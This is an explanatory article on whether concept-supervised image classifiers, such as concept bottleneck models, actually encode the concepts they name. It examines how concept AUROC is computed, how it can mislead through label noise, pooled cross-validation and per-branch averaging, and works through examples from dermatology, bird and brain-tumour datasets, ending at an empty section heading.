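# Do concept-supervised image classifiers encode the concepts they name? Concept AUROC and its limits

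## What is a concept-supervised image classifier, and what does it claim to explain?

A concept-supervised image classifier is a neural network that learns to predict both a class, such as a bird species or a disease, and a set of concepts from a picture. Concepts are named properties that a person could recognise in the picture, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". An ordinary classifier turns pixels into a class through millions of unnamed numbers. A concept-supervised one also outputs a number for each concept, in the hope that people can use these numbers to understand how it chose the class. "Supervised" means that the training images come with concept labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, contrast this with unsupervised concept learning, where the network forms its own intermediate units and people have to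 work out afterwards what the units stand for.

A classifier might sort skin lesions into two classes, melanoma and not melanoma, using photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that brings out structures below the surface. Its three concepts could be an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines), a blue-whitish veil (a hazy blue-white area) and irregular streaks (uneven dark lines near the border). All three come from the seven-point checklist, a scoring rule for dermatologists that *Diagnosing Skin Lesions from Images with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kawahara, 2019) sets out in full. The atypical network and the veil count two points each, and the streaks count one. Under the original rule, a total of three or more means melanoma.

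The concept encoder, written *g*, is the part of the model that computes a concept score for each concept from the image. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for the network, 0.8 for the veil and 0.3 for the streaks. The label predictor, *f*, turns these scores into a class. If *f* had learned exactly the checklist's weights, it would compute 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.7, which is above 3, and the output would be melanoma. (A real label predictor learns its weights from data, and nothing obliges them to match the checklist.)

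When *f* receives only the concept scores, the model is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Its prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *x* is the image, so the image can affect the prediction only through those three numbers. A user can also edit the scores to change the prediction. For example, a dermatologist who sees that there is no veil can replace the 0.8 with 0, which lowers the total to 2.1 and changes the output to not melanoma. Researchers call this kind of edit an intervention.

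### Two losses and three ways to train

Training needs a penalty for wrong concepts and a penalty for a wrong class. For concepts that are either present or absent, the usual concept loss is the binary cross-entropy, summed over the *k* concepts:

$$L_C = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[c_j \log \hat{c}_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-\hat{c}_j)\right]$$

Here $c_j$ is the concept label (1 or 0) and $\hat{c}_j$ is the score. The class loss is $L_Y = -\log \hat{p}(y)$, where $\hat{p}(y)$ is the model's probability for the correct class. Say the lesion is a melanoma with an atypical network and a veil but no irregular streaks, so the concept labels are 1, 1 and 0. The concept loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.69. If a logistic function converts the 0.7 points above the threshold into a probability, the probability of melanoma is 0.67 and the class loss is 0.40.

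Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and compared three ways of combining the losses.

- In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and *g* learns from the images, separately. The two meet only at test time, when *f* has to work with scores like 0.8 after learning from clean ones and zeros.
- In sequential training, *g* comes first. Then *f* learns from the outputs of the finished encoder and can adapt to its errors. The class labels still have no influence on *g*.
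- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where the number λ sets how much the concepts matter. Class errors now flow back into the encoder and change the concept scores.

Joint training can raise the score of a concept that is absent from the image. In the example, streaks are labeled absent, so the concept loss pushes their score of 0.3 down. The class loss pushes it up, because a higher streak score makes the correct answer, melanoma, more probable. At λ = 1 the concept loss is stronger and the score falls, but at λ = 0.01 the class loss is stronger and the score rises. As λ goes to zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows without limit, its result approaches that of sequential training.

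### The datasets and the original results

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets include concept labels. Researchers therefore reuse the same few. The standard one is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds judged whether each of 312 attributes was present and recorded how certain they were of each judgement. CUB also gives the positions of 15 body parts. The crowdworkers' judgements are instance-level labels, meaning that each image has its own.

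Most work on CBMs instead uses class-level labels, which are identical for every image of a species. Koh and colleagues made these by taking a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. The vote removes much of the noise in the labels (crowdworkers disagreed over whether a belly was red or rufous, for instance), but it also removes real differences between males and females and labels features that a given photograph does not show. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a bird whose leg colour is labelled even though its legs are not visible.

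Two medical collections have instance-level labels. OAI, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, contains 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. Each X-ray has a four-level severity grade and, in Koh and colleagues' version, labels for ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. Derm7pt, available through Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, covers 1,011 skin lesions, each with a diagnosis and labels for the seven checklist criteria. Nearly all the lesions have both a clinical photograph and a dermoscopy image.

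In 2009, researchers were already building systems for faces and animals that predicted attributes first and the class second, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could include the bottleneck and lose little accuracy. In their results below, RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical size of an error. For the OAI grade, it is measured in grade steps on a scale from 0 to 3. For the OAI concepts, it is measured in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would score about 1.

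| Model | CUB species error | CUB concept error | OAI grade RMSE | OAI concept RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network, no concept training | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

The standard network doesn't produce concept scores, so its concept figures come from a probe, a simple classifier fitted afterwards to the network's internal activations. Training on the concepts makes them easier to read out. The bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy on OAI, but it reduces accuracy on CUB by two to seven percentage points.

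On CUB, joint training lowers species error by more than four points compared with sequential training, but changes concept error by only 0.3 points. The class loss must have changed something that helps distinguish species but barely affects concept error. The 3% concept error is also measured against the majority vote for each species, and matching that vote is a weaker achievement than being right about the bird in the photograph.

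### Other routes from image to class

The scalar bottleneck, which represents each concept with one number, is the simplest design. Depending on the version, the label predictor receives each concept's score, the score rounded to 0 or 1, or the logit, the unbounded number from which the model computes the score. Koh and colleagues used logits for their sequential and joint models on CUB.

A scalar bottleneck runs into trouble when the concepts are too few for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a test of this from photographs of celebrities, with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six such concepts allow only 64 combinations, so even perfect concept labels could not separate the classes. Their answer, the concept embedding model or CEM, gives each concept a vector. From the image, the network computes two vectors for concept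 *i*: $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{-}$ for "absent". A scoring function reads the pair and outputs the concept score $\hat{p}_i$, and the score then mixes the two:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^{-}$$

The label predictor, usually a single linear layer, takes the concatenation of all the mixed vectors as input. Training is joint and randomly replaces some concept scores with the true concept labels, so that the label predictor learns to use corrected scores.

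For the skin lesion, a veil score of 0.8 gives a vector that is 80% the "veil" vector and 20% the "no veil" vector. If a dermatologist sets the score to 0, the label predictor receives only the "no veil" vector. But the network computes both vectors from each image, so they can differ between two lesions with the same scores. If each vector has 16 entries, the label predictor uses 48 numbers for the three concepts, while the user sees only three scores. Two lesions that both show 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 can therefore get different diagnoses.

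Other models add an openly separate path. The label predictor receives the concept scores together with extra features from the image, in a "residual" or "sidechannel". Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write the whole family in one form,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z} p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

where *z* is whatever travels through the sidechannel, and they count CEMs as members. In their most extreme case, *z* is a single unit that already encodes the class. A linear label predictor can then put all its weight on that unit and none on the concepts. The concept scores may still be excellent, and they have no part in the decision.

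The case for such designs is practical. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept sets are normally incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a task will need. A model that classifies animals without the concept "scales" will have trouble with reptiles, even if it predicts fur and stripes well.

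In the loosest arrangement, the concepts are an auxiliary output. The same image features feed both the concept outputs and the class output, with no connection from the concepts to the class. Kawahara's network for Derm7pt works this way, and its loss sums eight terms, one for each checklist criterion and one for the diagnosis. Melanoma can therefore be predicted from either the diagnosis output or the sum of checklist points for the predicted criteria, and the two can disagree. Koh and colleagues tried a multitask model of this kind on CUB. Its species error of 16.2% was the lowest of any model they tested, but they left it out of further comparisons because editing its concepts doesn't change the class prediction.

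### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose a screen shows "melanoma: pigment network 0.9, veil 0.8, streaks 0.3". A reader may conclude that the lesion has a veil, that the model based the veil score on the veil itself, and that the veil counted towards melanoma as it would for a dermatologist. Any of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

It is easiest to check whether the classifier predicts the concept correctly, because this only requires comparing its scores with the concept labels. Koh and colleagues reported concept error, and papers on CUB usually report its complement, concept accuracy. Another measure is concept AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it.

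A concept score is grounded if it rests on the right evidence. If most lesions with a veil in the training set are also large and dark, an encoder can score the veil accurately from size and darkness alone, and it will stay accurate on test images from the same clinic. Koh and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a model can learn spurious correlations and still reach high concept accuracy if the validation data have the same skew. Class-level labels make this easier, because an encoder that recognises the species from any cue can get all 112 concept labels right without using the beak to score "curved beak".

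Sensible use concerns the step from concepts to class. A label predictor might ignore the veil by giving it a weight of zero, or give it a negative weight, so that a correctly detected veil lowers the probability of melanoma. A model can sensibly rely on a concept that doesn't cause the class. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which could be a good predictor of arthritis grade without causing arthritis. The reader assumes that the class depends on the displayed scores, in a direction an expert would accept. A scalar bottleneck guarantees the dependence but not its direction. With a CEM or a sidechannel, the degree of dependence has to be measured, and in a multitask model the class does not depend on the displayed scores at all.

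These claims do not quite match the criteria researchers commonly use to judge concept-based models. Espinosa Zarlenga lists three such criteria: accurate class predictions, accurate concept predictions, and class predictions that improve when a user supplies true concepts. None directly measures which part of the image a concept score came from.

Authors also move from one claim to a stronger one. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) train the diagnostic layer of their skin-lesion model on frozen concept representations and write that this makes the layer map "pure semantic concepts" to diseases. Freezing the encoder stops the class loss from altering the representations during that step, but it does not make them pure, because a component that predicts a concept may also encode other information.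 *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) raises this objection against CBMs in general. In the final training step, Wu and colleagues also unfreeze the encoder and train it jointly with the diagnostic layer, so the class loss can then alter the representations.

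## How is concept AUROC computed, and what does the number say?

Concept AUROC comes from comparing images in pairs. Take one image that has the concept and one that lacks it, and check which gets the higher concept score. AUROC is the share of such pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher, and a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

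Here $s^{+}$ is the score of a random image with the concept (a positive) and $s^{-}$ is the score of a random image without it (a negative). Suppose a skin-lesion model gives veil scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three lesions with a blue-whitish veil, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four without one. Pairing each positive with each negative gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four negatives, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than every negative except the 0.7. The positive scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

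A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1 and a reversed one gives 0. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a model that outputs the same score for every image gets exactly 0.5, because all its pairs are ties. Many papers call this quantity AUC, and some multiply it by 100.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and drawing that curve is another way to compute it. Each threshold gives a rule that calls the veil present in every lesion scoring at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of veiled lesions the rule catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of veil-free lesions it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate traces the curve. In the example, the positive at 0.9 raises the curve to 1/3, the negative at 0.7 moves it 1/4 to the right, the positives at 0.6 and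 0.4 raise it to 1, and the last three negatives take it to the right-hand edge. The area underneath is two rectangles, 1/4 × 1/3 and 3/4 × 1, which add up to 10/12 again. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) showed that this area always equals the probability of ranking a random diseased patient above a random healthy one.

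### Ranking and accuracy can disagree

Halving all seven scores keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but concept accuracy changes. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) counts a concept as present when its score is 0.5 or more, and defines concept accuracy as the share of correct answers. The original scores are right for five of the seven lesions (71%). After halving, all the scores are below 0.5, so the model is right only for the four lesions without a veil (57%).

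Accuracy also depends on how common a concept is. If one image in five has the concept, a model that outputs 0.1 for every image is 80% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested several models on CUB's instance-level labels, and concept accuracy and AUROC ranked three of them in opposite orders. The joint CBM had a concept accuracy of 80.2% and an AUROC of 64.0 (on the 100-point scale), and a CEM had 79.8% and 66.6. A more constrained model, which computes each concept score from a single small patch of the image, had a lower accuracy, 74.8%, but a higher AUROC, 70.2. It ranked images better than the other two but put more of them on the wrong side of its threshold. It is hard to say why, because the constrained model also used a different backbone network and images cropped around the bird. With class-level labels, which a model can match by recognising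 the species, the CBM scored higher than the constrained model on both measures.

### The choices behind a reported figure

A model with 112 concepts has 112 AUROCs, but a results table often has room for only one. The safer summary is the mean over concepts. Pooling all image–concept pairs into a single AUROC can give a high score to a model whose outputs reflect only how common each concept is. For example, suppose one concept is present in 90% of images and another in 10%, and a model outputs 0.9 for the common concept and 0.1 for the rare one on every image. Each concept separately has an AUROC of 0.5, but the pooled AUROC is 0.90 because most of the positives belong to the common concept and most of the negatives to the rare one.

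The mean hides the spread across concepts. For example, nine concepts at 0.85 and one at 0.35 average 0.80. The mean also gives a concept with five positive test images the same weight as one with five hundred. If a test set has no positives for a concept, there are no pairs to compare, so its AUROC is undefined.

A classifier can have a high AUROC for a rare concept even if most of the images it flags don't have that concept. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the images with the concept and 20% of those without it. If 2% of images have the concept, then out of 1,000 images, 16 are flagged correctly and 196 are flagged wrongly.

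AUROC needs exactly two groups, so a concept with several grades must first be split into positives and negatives. *ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies brain tumours from microscope slides, grades necrosis (dead tissue) as absent, focal, definite or pseudopalisading (tumour cells line up around the dead area). Suppose four slides, one of each grade in that order, score 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. If any necrosis counts as positive, the AUROC is 1. If only the upper two grades count, it is 0.75, because the definite case scores below the focal one. The paper describes a separate yes-or-no training target for each grade, 19 in all for five graded concepts, but reports one AUROC per concept in each branch of the model without specifying how the grades were split.

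Missing labels require a similar decision. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the graded concepts from pathology reports, and when a report doesn't mention a concept, they leave that slide out of the concept loss. Leaving it out of the AUROC too would restrict the test to slides on which the pathologist thought the concept worth mentioning, which may be the clearer cases. Furby and colleagues instead set missing training labels to absent and uncertain ones to present in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Doing this in a test set keeps every image but makes some labels wrong.

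### Combining the results of several folds

With small datasets, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into parts called folds, then for each fold, they train a model on the other folds and test it on that one. They can then compute an AUROC within each fold and average the results, or pool the scores from all folds into one curve, as the *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026) describes for ten folds of medical-imaging data.

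Pooling compares scores from different models, which can bias the AUROC downwards. For example, if 5 of 20 images contain the concept and one image is held out at a time, holding out a positive leaves 4 positives among the 19 training images (21%), while holding out a negative leaves 5 (26%). A model that learns nothing from the images and just outputs the share of positives in its training data therefore gives every positive a lower score than every negative. Its pooled AUROC is 0, although it should be 0.5.

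Real models behave like this to some degree, because a model with little useful information tends to predict near the average. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran logistic regression on random data, holding out one case at a time, and got a mean AUROC of 0.23. Random forests, whose predictions stayed less close to the average, got 0.48. The bias shrinks as the folds grow and disappears if every fold has exactly the same share of positives, which is easy to arrange for one label but hard for ten concepts at once. It can also persist in ordinary cross-validation. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye-movement data, the pooled AUROC for one task averaged 0.41 on shuffled labels when the folds were unbalanced.

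Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids this bias, but each fold may contain too few examples for a precise estimate. *Validating the Validation* (2019) points out that with two positives and one negative in a fold, the AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes how to avoid both problems by holding out one positive and one negative at a time, so that the same model scores both. But this requires training a new model for every pair, which is rarely practical for a deep network.

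### How much can be chance?

Wang and colleagues have 199 slides and ten folds, which leaves about 20 test slides per fold. Suppose 5 of the 20 have a given concept and 15 don't. The usual estimate of how far an AUROC strays by chance is Hanley and McNeil's standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

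*A* is the true AUROC, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. $Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and $Q_2$ the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. The formula includes these terms because the pairs share images. If one negative outscores all five positives, all five of its pairs are misranked, so 75 pairs carry much less information than 75 independent comparisons.

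For a score with no information about the concept, *A* is 0.5 and both *Q*s are 1/3. The numerator is then 0.25 + 4 × 0.083 + 14 × 0.083 = 1.75. Dividing by 75 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. An uninformative score will reach 0.75 in roughly one in twenty of these folds and drop to 0.25 about as often. An AUROC of 0.75 in one fold is therefore not good evidence that the model has learned the concept, nor is 0.25 good evidence that it has learned the concept backwards.

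The estimate is less precise when the concept is rare. With 2 positives and 18 negatives, the standard error is 0.22. It falls to about 0.05 if all 199 slides contribute and a quarter of them have the concept. For comparison, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used the formula to check its sample size in advance. With about 41 patients in one group, 152 in the other, and an expected AUROC of 0.75, the study calculated a standard error of 0.047 and a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.84, and judged that precise enough.

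The formula uses only the AUROC and the two counts, whereas DeLong's method uses the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the two on forty sets of results from a program that screens molecules. They agree closely, and the largest disagreements are in the sets with only 8 and 16 positives. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent observations. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Repeated patients barely affect Wang and colleagues' main collection, whose 199 slides come from 196 patients. Their second collection has 208 slides from just 67 patients, so its effective sample is much smaller than the slide count.

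### What wrong labels do to AUROC

So far the labels have been correct. In practice some images that carry the label "veil" have no veil, and some that carry "no veil" have one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out what this does to AUROC when the errors are random. Let α be the share of images labelled positive that are really negative, and β the share of images labelled negative that are really positive. Then

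$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

If both labels in a pair are right, the probability that the labeled positive scores higher than the labeled negative is the true AUROC. If both are wrong, the probability is 1 minus the true AUROC. If only one is wrong, the pair contains two positives or two negatives, so the probability is 0.5. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives the formula. It shrinks the true AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the factor 1 − α − β, so a true AUROC of 0.90 falls and a true AUROC of 0.20 rises.

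If an annotator mislabels a random 10% of the images that have a concept and 10% of those that don't, the effect on a true AUROC of 0.90 depends on how common the concept is. If half of the images have the concept, α and β are both 0.1 and the measured AUROC is 0.82. If only a tenth have it, then among 1,000 images the annotator correctly labels 90 of the 100 positives and wrongly labels 90 of the 900 negatives as positive. Half of the images labeled positive are actually negatives, so α is 0.5, while β is only about 0.01. The measured AUROC is then 0.70, and even a perfect model's would be only about 0.74.

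This is a reason to be cautious about the instance-level results on CUB, where a single crowdworker labelled each image. An AUROC of 64 or 70 could come from a poor model or from a decent one tested against noisy labels, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

Counting missing labels as absent can mislabel positives as negatives, but not the reverse. If 5% of the images labelled negative are unrecorded positives, β is 0.05, α is 0, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.88.

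The formula assumes that labelling errors depend only on whether the concept is present, but they often depend on other features of the image too. People mislabel faint or partly hidden veils more often than obvious ones, for example. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats this harder case, where the error rate varies from image to image. If the training and test labels share the same mistakes, AUROC may not fall at all. Suppose the annotators of a bird collection always label rufous (reddish-brown) bellies as red, and the test set has 100 red bellies, 20 rufous ones and 180 of other colours. A model that perfectly learns these labels gives red and rufous bellies a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. Its AUROC is 1 against the annotators' labels but 0.95 against the true colours.

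Wang and colleagues' graded labels carry this risk because GPT-4 produced all of them. On a sample of 20 reports, GPT-4 agreed with a pathologist more than 85% of the time for necrosis and for cellularity (how densely the cells are packed), but only 70–75% of the time for mitotic activity (how many cells are dividing) and pleomorphism (how irregular they look). If GPT-4 consistently misreads certain phrases, and those phrases go with a certain look of the tissue, the classifier can learn the misreading and the test will count it as correct. This risk is lower for CheXpert because software extracted its training labels from radiology reports but eight radiologists labelled the test images, so a classifier that copies the software's mistakes will score lower.

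Random errors in the training labels can make the model itself worse. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that 10% noise in CUB's training labels lowered class accuracy by 16.6%, and that errors in the concept labels, not the class labels, caused nearly all of the drop. The choice of loss function can limit the harm. The experiments in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) added noise to CUB's labels with a probability of 10% where crowdworkers had been most certain, and a higher probability where they had been less certain. A CBM with the ordinary cross-entropy loss reached a concept AUROC of 0.876, and one with a preference-optimisation loss reached 0.913.

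### What a ranking leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, so it doesn't measure calibration. Concept scores are calibrated if they match how often the concept is present, so that about 80% of the images scoring 0.8 have it. The original veil scores and the halved ones have the same AUROC, but they can't both be calibrated. AUROC also doesn't show which threshold to use. A threshold of 0.4 works best for the original seven scores and classifies six lesions correctly, while the equivalent for the halved scores is 0.2.

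In a concept bottleneck model, the size of the scores affects the diagnosis. The lesion with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 had 3.7 checklist points, above the melanoma threshold of 3. If the encoder halved its scores for every lesion, all three concept AUROCs would stay the same, but this lesion's total would drop to 1.85 and the model would no longer classify it as melanoma. A label predictor trained sequentially could have adapted to the smaller scores, unlike one trained independently.

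For concepts that are physical quantities, the loss of scale can be almost total. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a bottleneck model on ultrasound videos of the heart. Its two concepts are the volume of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, when it is fullest (end-diastolic) and when it is emptiest (end-systolic). A fixed formula turns them into the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the chamber pumps out in a beat:

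$$\text{EF} = 100 \times \frac{V_{\text{ED}} - V_{\text{ES}}}{V_{\text{ED}}}$$

Volumes of 120 and 50 mL give an ejection fraction of 58%, and so do volumes of 1.2 and 0.5 mL. If the training loss depends only on the ejection fraction, it doesn't favour the realistic pair.

Han and Kim trained one version in just this way and tested it on 1,276 videos. The predicted volumes had a standard deviation of 0.1 mL. The true figures were 35.7 mL for end-systolic volume and 45.7 mL for end-diastolic volume. Every end-systolic prediction lay between 0.6 and 1.4 mL, when the real average was 43.7 mL. The ejection fractions were nonetheless about as accurate as those of a model with no concept layer, with a mean error of 6.9 percentage points against 7.1. The end-systolic predictions also kept a correlation of 0.63 with the true volumes. (For end-diastolic volume the correlation was −0.22, but Han and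 Kim regard its sign as meaningless when the predictions vary so little.)

A second version was also trained on the true volumes in millilitres. Its mean end-systolic error fell from 43 to 16 mL, while its ejection fraction error rose by 0.4 points. The correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.66, so anyone looking only at it would have thought the two versions nearly equal.

Han and Kim measured Pearson correlation, not AUROC, and a correlation of 0.63 doesn't convert into any particular AUROC. But both measures ignore scale, so dividing every predicted volume by 100 would change neither the correlation nor the AUROC for a concept such as "enlarged ventricle". The collapse to 0.1 mL is an extreme case, because that version had no concept labels to learn from, whereas training penalises a concept-supervised classifier for scores far from its labels. Even in the version that learned from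 millilitres, however, the predicted volumes varied only about half as much as the real ones.

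## What does a separate concept AUROC for each branch show?

Some models have parallel branches, each with its own scores for the same concepts and its own class output, and a final step combines the branches. A concept such as mitotic activity (how many cells are dividing) has a separate AUROC in each branch. Averaging these AUROCs can hide a branch that never learned the concept but still determines the class.

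Suppose a model with four branches classifies brain tumours as high-grade or low-grade. Branches 1 to 3 each have 10% of the weight in the class decision, and branch 4 has 70%. For simplicity, each branch uses its mitotic score as its score for "high-grade", and the model classifies a tumour as high-grade if the weighted total of these scores is at least 0.5.

| Slide | Many dividing cells? | Branches 1–3, each | Branch 4 | Plain average | Weighted total | Class |
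| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.76 | high-grade |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | low-grade |
| C | no | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.55 | high-grade |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.24 | low-grade |

Branches 1 to 3 rank the slides perfectly, so each has an AUROC of 1. Branch 4 has an AUROC of 0.5. The mean of the four AUROCs is 0.88, and the unweighted average of the branches' scores has an AUROC of 1. But the predicted class follows branch 4 on every slide, so B is classified as low-grade despite its many dividing cells and C as high-grade without them. A table with a row for each concept and a column for each branch would show the 0.5, and the branch weights would show how much branch 4 affects the predicted class.

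### The four experts of ConceptM³oE

Wang and colleagues report a separate concept AUROC for each branch of ConceptM³oE, their brain-tumour classifier. In this mixture-of-experts model, the branches are called experts, and a small network called the gate sets how much each one counts for a given slide.

The model receives two descriptions of the same microscope slide. For the first, a pretrained pathology network turns small patches of the slide into vectors, and the model combines them in a weighted average. The second is a cell graph, in which each node is a cell nucleus and links join neighbouring nuclei. The pathology report is used only to label five concepts about the tissue's appearance: cellularity, pleomorphism, mitotic activity, necrosis and Rosenthal fibres (thick protein deposits typical of one low-grade tumour). The hospital's staining records provide labels for five more concepts,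 which are protein markers, including ALK1 and GFAP (typical of glial cells).

The experts follow a design from *I2MoE* (2025), a general method for combining several types of data. The slide expert should capture what only the patches show, and the graph expert what only the cell graph shows. The redundancy expert should capture what both show, and the synergy expert what emerges only from the combination. All four nevertheless receive both inputs. What separates them is a training penalty, which for expert *e* is

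$$L_{\text{int}}^{e} = \sum_{m} s_e^m \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\mathbf{p}_e \,\|\, \mathbf{p}_e^{m}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_e$ is the expert's prediction from clean inputs, $\mathbf{p}_e^{m}$ is its prediction after random noise is added to input *m*, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. Training rewards the expert for changing its prediction when the sign $s_e^m$ is −1 and penalises the change when it is +1. For the slide expert, the sign is −1 for the patches and +1 for the graph, and for the graph expert it is the reverse. The sign is +1 for both inputs in the redundancy expert and −1 for both in the synergy expert.

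Each expert produces its own score for all ten concepts. The concept loss averages over the experts:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e}\frac{\sum_{n,k} m_{n,k}\,\ell(p_{e,n,k},\,t_{n,k})}{\sum_{n,k} m_{n,k}}$$

The score of expert *e* for concept *k* on slide *n* is $p_{e,n,k}$, and $t_{n,k}$ is the label. The mask $m_{n,k}$ is 1 if the label exists and 0 if the report doesn't mention the concept or the laboratory didn't do the stain. Every expert therefore learns from the same labels with the same weight. The model computes this loss separately for the tissue concepts and the markers. The loss doesn't involve the gate, which outputs four weights that add up to one and combine the experts' class outputs.

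### Good concept scores in the experts that count least

The main dataset has 199 slides in four classes: high-grade tumours, low-grade tumours, ependymomas and non-glial tumours. In each fold, the model trains on about 164 of them. Wang and colleagues chart the AUROC of every concept in every expert and give the numbers for four concepts in the text. The table lists these numbers with the average gate weights. Some of the weights are ranges or approximations, calculated from the reported weights and the fact that all the weights add up to one.

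| | Slide expert | Graph expert | Redundancy expert | Synergy expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cellularity, AUROC | near or below 0.5 | near or below 0.5 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.76–0.86 |
| Mitotic activity, AUROC | near or below 0.5 | near or below 0.5 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.76–0.86 |
| ALK1, AUROC | near or below 0.5 | near or below 0.5 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.76–0.86 |
| GFAP, AUROC | at least 0.81 | at least 0.81 | at least 0.81 | at least 0.81 |
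| Gate weight, high-grade | 0.18–0.25 | 0.562 | about 0.11 | 0.08–0.15 |
| Gate weight, low-grade | 0.11–0.18 | 0.527 | 0.215 | 0.08–0.15 |

Pathologists use cellularity and mitotic activity to grade tumours. On high-grade slides, the two experts that rank these concepts well get about a quarter or less of the gate weight. The graph expert gets more than half, although it learns few concepts well.

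Wang and colleagues also list a single AUROC of 0.761 for this version of the model. They don't say what it measures, but it is probably the mean concept AUROC, because the figures in its column are too low to fit the model's accuracy on tumour classes. A reader who saw only the 0.761 wouldn't know that two of the four experts can't rank slides by cellularity.

In one case study, a pathologist's report records six dividing cells per ten high-power fields, but the model's score for mitotic activity is 0.019. The model still correctly classifies the tumour as high-grade. Wang and colleagues show only one score per concept for this case and don't explain how they combined the four experts' scores, so it isn't clear which expert failed to detect the mitoses.

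### How the authors explain the pattern

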